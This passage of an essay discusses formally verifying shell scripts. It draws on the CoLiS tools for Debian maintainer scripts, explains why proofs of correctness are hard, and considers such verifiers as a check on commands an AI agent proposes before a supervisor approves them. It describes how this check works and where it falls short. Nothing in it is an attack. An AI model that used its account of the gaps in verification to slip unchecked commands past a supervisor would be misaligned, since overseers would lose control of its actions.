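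In *Towards the Formal Verification of Maintainer Scripts*, Treinen traces the work back to a bug in the cmigrep package. Its script deleted all `.el` files from a directory shared with other packages, so installing cmigrep could damage unrelated software. This violated a frame condition, which requires a package to leave other packages' files alone. A test on a machine without those other packages would have missed the fault.

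CoLiS translates a script into a simpler language and then looks for cases where the script would break one of Debian's rules. It does this by symbolic execution, the method Astrogator uses to work through a playbook without running it. *The CoLiS Platform for the Analysis of Maintainer Scripts in Debian* reports more than 150 violations that led to bug reports. Debian's developers had already fixed over half of them when the paper appeared.

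Finding faults is easier than proving that a script has none. As Treinen points out, such a proof holds only within the formal model. That model has to cover the shell language, which is complicated. In *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019), the CoLiS interpreter passed only 8 of 161 tests of shell behaviour, mostly because it lacked features such as `break`, the command that leaves a loop. It could still find numerous bugs in Debian's scripts, because a tool can search the scripts it supports and skip the rest. Such a tool doesn't help a supervisor who wants approval for a particular script that it skips.

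The model also has to cover every program that the script calls. Specifying how `rm` or `mkdir` changes a file system is manageable. `kubectl apply` or an AWS command-line call is harder to specify because it starts a series of changes on other machines, and an agent may use dozens of such programs in one session. An agent could restrict itself to commands that a verifier supports, but it would then lose many of the capabilities that made the shell attractive.

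A verifier that models the contents of files could check the `echo` command for LC_ALL. Given the condition that the last LC_ALL line must always read `LC_ALL=C` after the command runs, it would find a counterexample: a file with no final line break. The agent could then correct the command before running it. But someone has to supply the condition. The CoLiS researchers could take their conditions from Debian's written policy and apply them to thousands of scripts, whereas each user request needs its own condition, even if the agent makes the change entirely with commands.
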